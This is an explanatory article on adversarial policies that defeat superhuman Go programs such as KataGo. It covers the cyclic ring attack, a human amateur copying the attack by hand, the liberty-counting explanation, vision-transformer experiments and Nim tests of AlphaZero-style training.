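When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, the new adversary learned a strategy that does not depend on passing. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring of KataGo's own stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following tests.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
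|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary's win rates against the longest searches come from few games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91% at a million visits and from 58 to 84% at ten million, so it is uncertain how much the extra search helped KataGo. At ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes a search of a given size somewhat less effective. But even at 58%, the adversary would win more often than it loses against a system far stronger than any human.

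One game analysed by Wang and colleagues' expert shows how the attack develops. KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a square group of four stones that a strong player would consider dead. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

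At move 74 the adversary began to surround the KataGo stones that were forming a ring around the "dead" stones. This took more than 100 moves, and until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere and had no chance of recovery in the remaining 109 moves. In games like this, KataGo's value output typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

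The adversary wins or loses by large margins. The researchers' collection of games, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes ten against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up much of the board to set up one large capture, so if the capture fails it has almost nothing left.

This attack took far more computation than the pass attack. Training took 2,223 processor-days, or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, although the adversary played less than 2% as many games. Much of that computation went to KataGo's own search, especially in the later stages, when KataGo used up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary was effective well before training ended. At 4.7% of KataGo's training computation, it won 65% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits, and at 7.6% it won 94%.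 The computation percentages are probably all slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues divided by a deliberately low estimate of KataGo's total.

The adversary's strategy changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, it mostly won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties and surrounded by many single stones that KataGo could have taken. This strategy beat strong networks without search but won almost no games at 4,096 visits. At around 270 million steps, rings became its usual target. It did not learn to set traps in which the capture came several moves after KataGo's mistake until training neared 500 million steps. It then began to win consistently against KataGo with search.

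The attack also needs a large enough board. The adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the sizes on which it managed to build its rings.

### The adversary against amateurs

The novice among the authors beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White, and won even more easily against the pass adversary. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. (Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and the dan ranks of strong amateurs come after that.)

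Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 rating points above the best human. It would therefore beat the novice easily in ordinary play, so the results pass the three-player test for an exploit.

The comparison is imperfect because, against humans, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves, so it often expected the wrong replies. This may have caused some of its losses. Wang and colleagues doubt that correct predictions would have helped much, since the adversaries often did worse even against KataGo networks they hadn't trained against.

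The adversary's play against KataGo also suggests that the adversary is weak at Go in general. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* points out that the adversary often blunders away a winning position several times before it wins. KataGo rarely punishes these blunders, so training did little to eliminate them.

An early KataGo network, far weaker than the later ones, also resisted the finished attack better than they did. This was probably because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group in danger. The expert had noticed this in games from the middle of the adversary's training.

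### Why more search helps only slowly

KataGo's search spreads its visits by the rule given earlier, which gives each move a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n). For a move the search has not yet tried, n is 0. If the policy output gives that move a probability of 0.001, its bonus is 0.064c after 4,096 visits and about 3.2c after ten million. The bonus grows with the square root of the total number of visits, so doubling it takes four times as many visits.

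KataGo also starts an untried move at a value slightly below that of the current position, so the bonus has to make up this difference before the move gets its first visit. Suppose the difference is 0.2, c is 1.1, and the network rates the move, once the search tries it, 0.5 below the favourite on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Total visits | Bonus if still untried | Visits the move receives |
|---|---|---|
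| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 34.8 | 69 |

At 4,096 visits, the search never tries the move, even if it is the only one that saves the game. At ten million, the move gets only six visits, which have to cover every continuation. If the move's value becomes clear only after a second reply that also has a probability of 0.001, neither six visits nor 69 will reach that reply.

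More visits don't help either if the network rates every position before the capture as safe for KataGo. The search has to reach positions close enough to the capture for that estimate to change.

Wang and colleagues checked how much search KataGo needs in real positions. Their expert chose ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The team then let KataGo search those positions for longer, and did the same with six short traps in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

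| Visits | Winning move found, ten games | Winning move found, six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo needed roughly 150 times its original search to solve most of these positions, and at 500,000 visits it still missed three of the 16. In the last of the short traps, it was still wrong at a million visits and right at 2.5 million. The samples are small, and the expert picked positions with a clear right and wrong answer, but the improvement is steady enough to show that more search helps.

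The fully trained adversary partly offsets this by setting longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In 25 of the earlier version's wins against low-search KataGo, the average was 6.4.

In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for a single move. It still chose a losing move in all five. By the calculation above, a search that long gives dozens of visits to a move with a probability of 0.001, so a low policy output for the saving move probably doesn't fully explain the failures. The network must also have misjudged the positions that followed, or the danger appeared only after further moves that the search hardly tried.

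The adversary's own mistakes also contribute to its falling win rate when KataGo uses more visits. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and the expert found that in five of them it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. It found the right move in all five positions when it simulated KataGo as using search instead of playing without it. Simulating 10 visits was enough in two of the positions, but the hardest required 100,000. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search would therefore probably have won more than 82% of the games. Giving the adversary more visits of its own did not help, as it did best with between 128 and 600.

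### How far the results reach

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries only against KataGo, but they also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs, so the weakness is probably not confined to KataGo. But these win rates of 4 to 6% are far below the 97% it reached against KataGo, and the adversary was again predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. The games don't show how well an adversary trained against either program would do.

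The results apply to KataGo's networks as of 2022. KataGo has since trained on positions from the attack, so the same win rates are unlikely against a current version.

KataGo was also fixed, meaning that it learned nothing between games and kept making the same kind of mistake. A human who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably be careful the next time. Wang and colleagues point out that people normally use trained systems in this fixed form. But the attacker needed about a million games against a private copy, which would be impractical against a system available only through an online service with usage limits. A human opponent can skip this training by copying the finished strategy.

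Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Chess is the natural comparison, but nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a top chess engine, in which a trained adversary reliably beats the engine but still loses to amateurs. Lack of access doesn't explain this, since Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are both free to download and run.

The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that chess engines are safe, because no one has published an attempt on the scale of the one against KataGo. Chess may well be harder to attack in this way, because it has no equivalent of a ring of stones that takes 100 moves to surround and is worth a third of the board, and an adversary that plays badly while it prepares a trap could easily be checkmated first. Stockfish's search also follows forcing lines to a great depth, whether or not a network considers them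 likely. Leela Chess Zero would be a closer comparison with KataGo because it follows AlphaZero's method.

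## The same exploit played by hand

The trained adversary needed about a million games to learn the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned it by studying records of the adversary's games, then played it without computer help during the game.

Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, compares his level to that of an international master in chess, which is well below the best professionals. In an ordinary game without a handicap, he would have almost no chance against a strong Go program.

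### Pelrine's results

| Opponent | Conditions | Result for Pelrine |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won every time |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

JBXKata005 was a custom version of KataGo with a rank of 9 dan on KGS. It had no connection to the research team, and Pelrine could not submit positions to its network the way the adversary had with KataGo's. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. In the game at 100,000 visits, he played against a newer KataGo network, which Wu had trained for a tournament. According to *Human games*, it should be at least as strong as the network the adversary trained against.

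Fifteen games are enough to show that the attack was reliable against this bot. The 95% confidence interval for Pelrine's win rate runs from 68% to nearly 100%. The nine games against Leela Zero give a much wider interval, 30% to 93%. The single wins at 100,000 visits show only that the attack can work against that much search.

### One game in stages

Pelrine played White against KataGo at 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had placed a small group in the upper right, where KataGo could surround it. According to the forum post describing the attack, this group should have barely enough room to live, though dead stones in the program's territory also work.

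KataGo then built a wall around the group. By move 95 the wall was a ring with a gap, and Pelrine had arranged the position so that filling the gap was KataGo's best move. KataGo could still win after completing the ring if it defended the ring in time.

Meanwhile, Pelrine was surrounding the ring from outside, and he closed it in by move 122. This outer wall can be quite loose because it only has to stop the ring from connecting to a safe group.

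The attacker then races to fill the ring's liberties, one per move, before the program can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it or part of the outer wall. Suppose the ring has eight liberties, a dead group inside it has five, and they share none. The program can ignore two of the attacker's moves and still capture the inner group in time. If it ignores a third, both groups have five liberties left and it is the attacker's turn, so the attacker captures the ring first.

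A human who counts the liberties at the start may conclude that the attacker can't win such a race. The forum post advises starting it anyway, because the program tends to play elsewhere, often making small, safe moves as if it had already won. The attacker may occasionally have to answer a threat, and needs to secure enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes the tactic as surrounding the program while distracting it elsewhere. By move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in the upper right, and it resigned.

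KataGo's late resignation fits the pattern of the adversary's games, in which KataGo usually put its own winning chances above 99% until shortly before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues picked at random, though, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, while the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly.

Pelrine's other published games followed a similar timetable.

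| Opponent | Inner group taking shape | Ring surrounded | Program resigned, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Pelrine took risks in these games that a good human opponent would have punished. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connecting move to go after the ring, and Leela Zero could still have survived at move 156 by capturing one of his surrounding groups. In the nine-stone game, the bot's handicap stones surrounded his inner group from the start, and his outer wall had so many gaps that the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones. It did neither, and Pelrine captured the ring, which was worth more than the whole handicap.

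### The attack on other Go systems

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In these games, both programs searched deeply enough to beat KataGo at 128 visits more than half the time.

Tony Wang, the novice who beat the adversary, argued in a reply to the forum post that even these low rates reveal a flaw. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for a place among the world's best 250. The adversary won that often against programs stronger than any human, yet it lost to Wang. He added that its wins against both programs came from the cyclic attack.

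Wang and colleagues report that other players have used the attack to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. *Vision transformer*, a page by the same research group, also lists the closed-source program Golaxy as vulnerable. These reports show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't include win rates, so we can't tell from them how easy each program is to beat.

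Wu found the same thing by testing positions instead of playing games. He gave positions with large rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which is another independent copy of AlphaZero's method. All three misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo did.

It is less clear how strong a player has to be. According to Mezha.Media, Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. According to the forum post, its readers probably could not do it themselves. In RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on a Go forum, one contributor mentions a 5-kyu player, several ranks below Pelrine, who reported success against KataGo, but this is a single second-hand report.

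### Why people adapted better than the program

Part of the difference arises because the adversary's search modeled Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo as if they would reply like KataGo. Pelrine could see how Leela Zero replied and change his plan, much as Kasparov changed his approach during the 1996 match.

The adversary had also learned how to get one particular program to build a ring. Wu notes that programs prefer different moves, which can make a ring easier or harder to set up, but he thinks the win rates were low mainly because nobody trained the adversary against those programs. A human who understands the idea knows what the finished position must look like and can look for another way to reach it.

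Pelrine is also much better at Go than the adversary. He could defend his outer wall, judge how many points he needed and find the right moves in the final race. The adversary often blundered at these stages, and another program might exploit those blunders more than KataGo did.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the conditions differed. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the adversary played it at up to 40,000. Nobody has published a match in which a human and the adversary attack the same program at the same settings.

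### Attacks on later versions of KataGo

KataGo began training on cyclic positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then presented new adversaries that beat its later networks. Pelrine, a co-author, tried to copy three of the adversaries' attacks, each against the strongest network from December 2023. *Positional adversarial training* describes his games.

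| Attack | Trained adversary's win rate | Pelrine's win | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits | No search | Several at 256 and 512 visits, others for lack of points |
| "Continuous" cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 512 visits | More than 20 |
| "Big" cyclic attack | 56% at 65,536 visits, against a May 2024 network | 4,096 visits | 2 |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, the adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to one already in danger, letting the adversary capture both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but superko forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Capturing the two stones gives one of the adversary's dead groups a second eye, which brings the group back to life.

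Pelrine prepared three such shapes in his winning game, and KataGo gave away stones twice, at moves 193 and 215. He also kept his position free of weaknesses that KataGo could threaten, because an exchange of moves elsewhere changes the whole-board position and makes the recapture legal. When KataGo used search, he could still set up the shapes, but it no longer gave away the stones. The researchers suspect that the trick then requires a precise balance between the values KataGo assigns to moves all over the board. The trained adversary can achieve this balance at 512 visits, but a human can't easily see or learn it.

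The continuous cyclic attack was also hard to copy. In several failed attempts, Pelrine built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo defended in time. He finally succeeded by adding a second threat. His move 277 took away a liberty from the ring and also threatened to cut off a chain of stones attached to it. Saving the chain would have cost KataGo the ring. KataGo left the chain, and Pelrine captured it. At move 280, KataGo could still have rescued the ring by capturing some of the stones inside it. It would then have had a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere and lost.

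Threatening the chain was valuable in itself, so the move did not have to look like part of an attack on the ring. The researchers think this kind of disguise was essential here, but one win after more than 20 failures is weak evidence for any single explanation.

The big cyclic attack uses a larger ring. Pelrine won with it on his third attempt, when KataGo was using eight times as much search. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo would have had to detect the danger many moves ahead. KataGo made an eye for the ring at move 142 and later threatened to break out, but then let Pelrine wall it in. At move 232 it missed a chance to reach a seki, in which neither side can safely capture the other, and Pelrine took the ring at move 253.

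Pelrine also beat a program that Tseng and colleagues had built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The program played with 65,536 visits, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of the best professionals with half as many.

The extra training therefore made the attack harder for Pelrine, who had won 14 of 15 games against the KGS bot, but not impossible. The gift attack also shows that people do not always adapt better than programs. A human can copy an attack based on a general idea, but has much more trouble with one that depends on small differences in the program's calculations.

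### Does a strategy found by computer count?

One commenter on the forum post objected that humans had not really found a way to beat KataGo, because the strategy they used came from a training program that took about a tenth of the computing power spent on KataGo. Players and professionals had used KataGo for years without discovering that strategy. The commenter compared this to querying a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times to find a weakness, in which case it would be debatable who had beaten Carlsen.

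The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, that nobody credits the computer with their wins, and that what matters is whether the player has to understand anything. No human can memorise replies to everything KataGo might do, so Pelrine had to take a general idea from the game records and apply it to new positions. The author conceded that a win over Carlsen would mean little if the computer had found a few fixed moves that made him start playing very badly.

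Pelrine's games support the author on this point, because he beat several programs, from different positions and at different handicaps. But they don't show that people could have found the attack alone. Wu says in the Go forum discussion that the misjudgement of rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021. However, large rings that are not already safe are very rare in ordinary games, and nobody knew that a player could produce them regularly. Wang and colleagues didn't hear of the weakness until after they had trained their adversary.

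Tseng and colleagues report that after the attack became public, online players extended it by finding other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, and KataGo's training then included those too.

People had found other weaknesses without a trained adversary. One involves the flying dagger, a very complicated corner opening that Go programs have often played badly. Ryan Li, a professional, started it in his first game against the vision transformer program, took an early lead and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch and lost by four points. Li's opening was sound play that a human might also have mishandled, so his win is more like Kasparov's in 1996 than Pelrine's.

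### Is a system that loses this way superhuman?

The forum post's author argued in its title that if strong human players can reliably beat the best Go programs, those programs are probably not superhuman. The author had first described Go as no longer "solved", but changed the wording after readers pointed out that a game is solved when the result of perfect play is known.

In the replies, one reader asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since it used 100,000 visits against him and ten million in some of the adversary's games. Another answered that even with 100,000 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human. A third suggested that only KataGo had the flaw, but withdrew the point after Tony Wang described the results against other programs.

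The remaining disagreement is over whether "superhuman" means that a system would beat every human in ordinary play, as KataGo would, or that no human can beat it, which is not true of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues propose a separate term, human-robust, for the stricter standard. To test a system, they imagine an all-knowing observer who chooses moments in a game at which a person of ordinary skill takes over. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result, the system is not human-robust.

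None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets this standard. In a cyclic attack, a person who takes over from the program only has to capture the group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured, and they judge that amateurs would manage this virtually every time. The standard is reasonable because a program does not fail it merely by losing to a stronger program in a position that no ordinary player could have saved.

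Ratings can't settle the question, because they assume one number describes a player's strength. By the usual formula, 14 wins in 15 games would put Pelrine about 460 points above JBXKata005, and so above every professional who is weaker than the bot. Nobody believes he would beat those professionals. Shin Jin-seo, who is far stronger than Pelrine, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in 2026 and won two of three games with ordinary play. Pelrine gave an earlier version a nine-stone handicap and won with the cyclic attack.

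## Why the network misjudges cyclic groups

A beginner at Go can tell that a surrounded ring is in danger by counting its liberties, but KataGo's value output tends to stay above 99% until about one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these estimates against the actual results and compared it with the error in ordinary self-play. In games the adversary won, the error stayed unusually large for most of the game and approached the normal level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

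KataGo's inputs mark groups with up to three liberties, which gives the network some help with counting. This reduces an older problem in which Go programs occasionally missed that a very large group was one move from capture. But a ring can be beyond saving while it still has several liberties, as in Pelrine's even game against JBXKata005.

### Counting liberties around a ring

In replies to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu traced the error to the way KataGo's convolutional network handles information. In each layer, the network calculates new numbers for every point from that point and the eight around it, so information from further away has to pass through many layers. KataGo's global pooling covers the whole board at once, but it doesn't show which liberties belong to which group.

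Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along a group. In his example, a stone with one liberty of its own receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and passes a total of four to the west. Each stone can then add its own liberties to the totals arriving from every side. This gives the right answer for any group that branches like a tree, because only one route connects any two stones. In a ring, totals can travel in both directions and return to where they started.

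This invented example compares a straight row of 12 stones with a ring of 12. Every third stone has one liberty, so each group has four liberties. At each step, every stone's totals move one place further in both directions. The table shows the count at a stone that has a liberty, which in the row is the stone at one end.

| Steps | Count in the row | Count in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
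| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 24 | 4 | 17 |

The row's count stops at the correct number, but the ring's keeps growing because it repeatedly adds the same four liberties from both sides. An opponent needs only four moves to capture this ring, but a program that relied on a count of 9 or 17 would treat it as safe and play elsewhere. Nobody has found such totals inside KataGo's network, and the real calculation is bound to be messier.

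To count correctly, the network would have to track which points it had already included. Wu notes that programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points. The code is shorter and needs less memory without a list of visited points, and it works unless the connections form a loop.

KataGo had little need to learn the harder method during training. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

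The best evidence for Wu's account comes from positions he edited. When he broke the ring in positions that KataGo misjudged, but left the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. The post's author doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo handles them well until the surrounding stones form a large ring.

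Wu was more than 70% confident that the general explanation is right, even if some details are wrong. The edited positions show that the ring matters, but they would fit other faulty rules too. In ordinary games, a large group that encloses dead enemy stones is nearly always safe, because capturing those stones gives it room for eyes. A network that had learned to treat every such group as alive would also misjudge rings, even if it counted nothing twice.

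Wang and colleagues' expert found that KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone still missing, even though totals should not be able to circulate through a gap. Perhaps the network treats two stones as connected when the opponent has no realistic way to separate them, but nobody has tested this.

### Activations with and without a ring

Wang and colleagues also examined the network's activations, the numbers each layer calculates and passes on. The layers they compared most closely have 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. They ran the network without search on pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best next moves, the liberties and the fate of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions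 very differently.

The activations for the two positions were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other pairs of positions.

| Pair of positions | Difference in the same channels of layer 26 |
|---|---|
| From a game between a human and KataGo, doomed ring complete or broken | Strong |
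| Built by hand, doomed ring complete or broken | Strong |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games, safe ring complete or incomplete | Visible but weaker |
| Adapted from the same game, ring broken in both positions | Nothing unusual |

The last pair was a control. It shows that moving a stone does not by itself produce the effect.

They also ran two networks on the same ring position, the one their adversary had beaten and a later one trained on rings. The same channels stood out again, so training on rings had changed the network's response to the position in much the same way as removing the ring did.

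These comparisons show where the effect of a ring is easiest to see, but the error may begin in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues compared nine successive versions of the network, the last two of which had trained on rings. The newest version gradually began to differ from the rest after about layer 11, and the gap was especially large around layers 21 and 22. The researchers therefore caution that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They suggest making targeted changes to these channels, which would be a stronger test. If the changes corrected KataGo's judgement of rings and little else, the channels would clearly be part of the cause.

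The channels could also encode the network's estimate of who is winning. Their differences cover the entire board, and the sign depends on whose turn it is, as expected of such an estimate. Misjudging a doomed ring as safe would change the estimate regardless of where in the network the mistake arose. If so, layer 26 would contain the result of the misjudgement but reveal little about how the network reached it.

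Other studies of Go networks have not settled the matter. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the same forum discussion that a group looking into liberty counting had not got very far, though she thought a rough explanation of the cyclic attack was probably within reach. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) breaks KataGo's value output down into contributions from combinations of stones. A fairly small number of combinations accounts for the output, but most involve many stones, which makes them hard to interpret. A list of combinations would also not show whether the network had counted a liberty twice while computing the output.

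### A Go program without convolutions

If the error came from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that could connect distant points directly might avoid it. Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer, which can do this, would have less trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, each patch can receive information from any other patch.

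The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and search, and used a similar self-play method to train vision transformers with 4, then 8, then 16 layers. They started training the larger networks on games played by the smaller ones. All the training games came from vision transformers, so the program could not have learned to misjudge cyclic groups by imitating KataGo. Training took 563 processor-days.

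The test is informative only if the new program is strong, so Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating from games against KataGo. Their estimate at 32,768 visits is just below the highest rating any human has reached. With twice as many visits, the program also played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and rose to ninth place. Strong professionals rarely play there, so the researchers paid two of them to play test games.

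| Professional | Time per player before overtime | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Yilun Yang, 7 dan | 90 minutes | Won by 12 points |
| Ryan Li, 4 dan | 5 minutes | Lost by resignation |
| Ryan Li, rematch | 5 minutes | Won by 4 points |

The program's exact strength is hard to judge from three games in which Li had very little time. His win with the flying dagger opening is still informative, because it showed that the program had developed a weakness similar to that of early KataGo versions, even though its network was different. KataGo misplayed this opening until its developers added positions from it to the training games, and Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions.

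The new program also had the weakness with rings. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits, close to its success rate against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new program for another 409 processor-days. This version won 78% of its games even when the program used 65,536 visits, a level at which they estimate the program is superhuman. According to *Vision transformer*, this adversary typically lets the program control a huge centre, and the ring and the stones around it eventually fill most of that area.

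Tseng and colleagues considered the objection that 16 layers might be too few to follow a large ring all the way round. If so, the program should do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter. It still lost many games to the attack on a 13-by-13 board, which is only slightly larger than the 12-by-12 minimum the original adversary needed to beat KataGo.

The researchers also built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly, at 6.5% for White. A somewhat deeper network would therefore probably not solve the problem, although they don't rule out that a much deeper one might.

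For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by the same method. The adversary they prepared for the vision transformer easily beat this network too, so its strategy did not depend on anything specific to transformers. In both types of network, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the program got stronger. It appeared at a lower playing strength in the convolutional network, so transformers may be slightly more resistant.

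The experiment shows that the weakness does not require convolution, but it does not refute Wu's idea that the network learned an easier rule for counting liberties. A transformer can connect distant points directly, but training doesn't force it to use that ability to count correctly. If rings are rare, a rule that works on every other shape will produce almost the same results as correct counting.

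### Self-play or neural networks in general

Tseng and colleagues see AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general as the two main remaining possible causes. In self-play both sides share one judgement, so if it is wrong about cyclic groups, few games will test it. All the strong Go programs known to have this weakness were trained largely through self-play.

Other evidence suggests that self-play isn't essential. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They tested both on 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied from their work on the cyclic adversary.

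| | Convolutional network | Network that also has transformer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in recognising rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Probability of falling for the attack | 70% | 24% |

The convolutional network did badly even though it had never played against itself. Large rings are also rare in human games, so the more likely common cause is that the training games contained too few of them, whoever played those games. But the test covered only 24 games, and both networks were much weaker than the version of KataGo that the adversary beat.

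Ju and colleagues' second network, which alternates transformer and convolutional layers, did much better on rings. It also improved from 59% to 80% at recognising ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Convolution may therefore make the error more likely without being necessary for it.

A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. KataGo's estimates for many ring positions changed greatly within two months after Wu began starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from them, so the network could learn at least some cases. But he also found some kinds of ring much harder for it to learn than others, and Tseng and colleagues found that programs trained on large numbers of rings still lost to new variants. A human who understands one cyclic attack can recognise the others, because the same liberty count applies to all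 of them. The networks appear to learn particular kinds of ring without learning that general rule.

One commenter on the forum post argued that both causes could operate together. If a network cannot learn a general rule for rings, an attacker who builds them in the top left corner teaches it to be careful only there, and can then win in the top right. While the network learns to defend the second corner, it forgets how to defend the first, so the attacker can return there and repeat the cycle. Tseng and colleagues' repeated rounds of training support only part of this argument, because their program kept losing to new variants but largely kept its defences against the old ones.

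## Tests where the right answer is known

A match reveals an error only if an opponent reaches the position and punishes the mistake. Researchers can look for errors without an opponent if they can learn the right answer another way. In a solved game, a program can compute the result of perfect play from any position. In chess, some changes to a position cannot affect its value, so if a program gives the two versions different values, at least one is wrong. For some positions, a person can prove the result. Such tests cover positions that opponents rarely reach, but they don't show whether an opponent could reach the positions where a program errs.

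### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Taking the exclusive-or of the heap sizes in binary shows who is winning. This operation gives 1 for each column with an odd number of 1s and 0 for each column with an even number. If every column gives 0, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win.

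Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 counters.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move can win by taking two counters from the first heap. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. Any move by the opponent changes one heap and makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. The first player therefore takes the last counter.

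In *Impartial Games* (2022, later revised), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. The smallest game had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger ones added heaps of 11 and 13.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | How often the value output picked the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, as good as guessing |

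With seven heaps, the policy output's first choice was also hardly better than a random move. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish an expert from a champion. An expert finds the best move in any legal position, while a champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position and can steer the game towards positions it knows.

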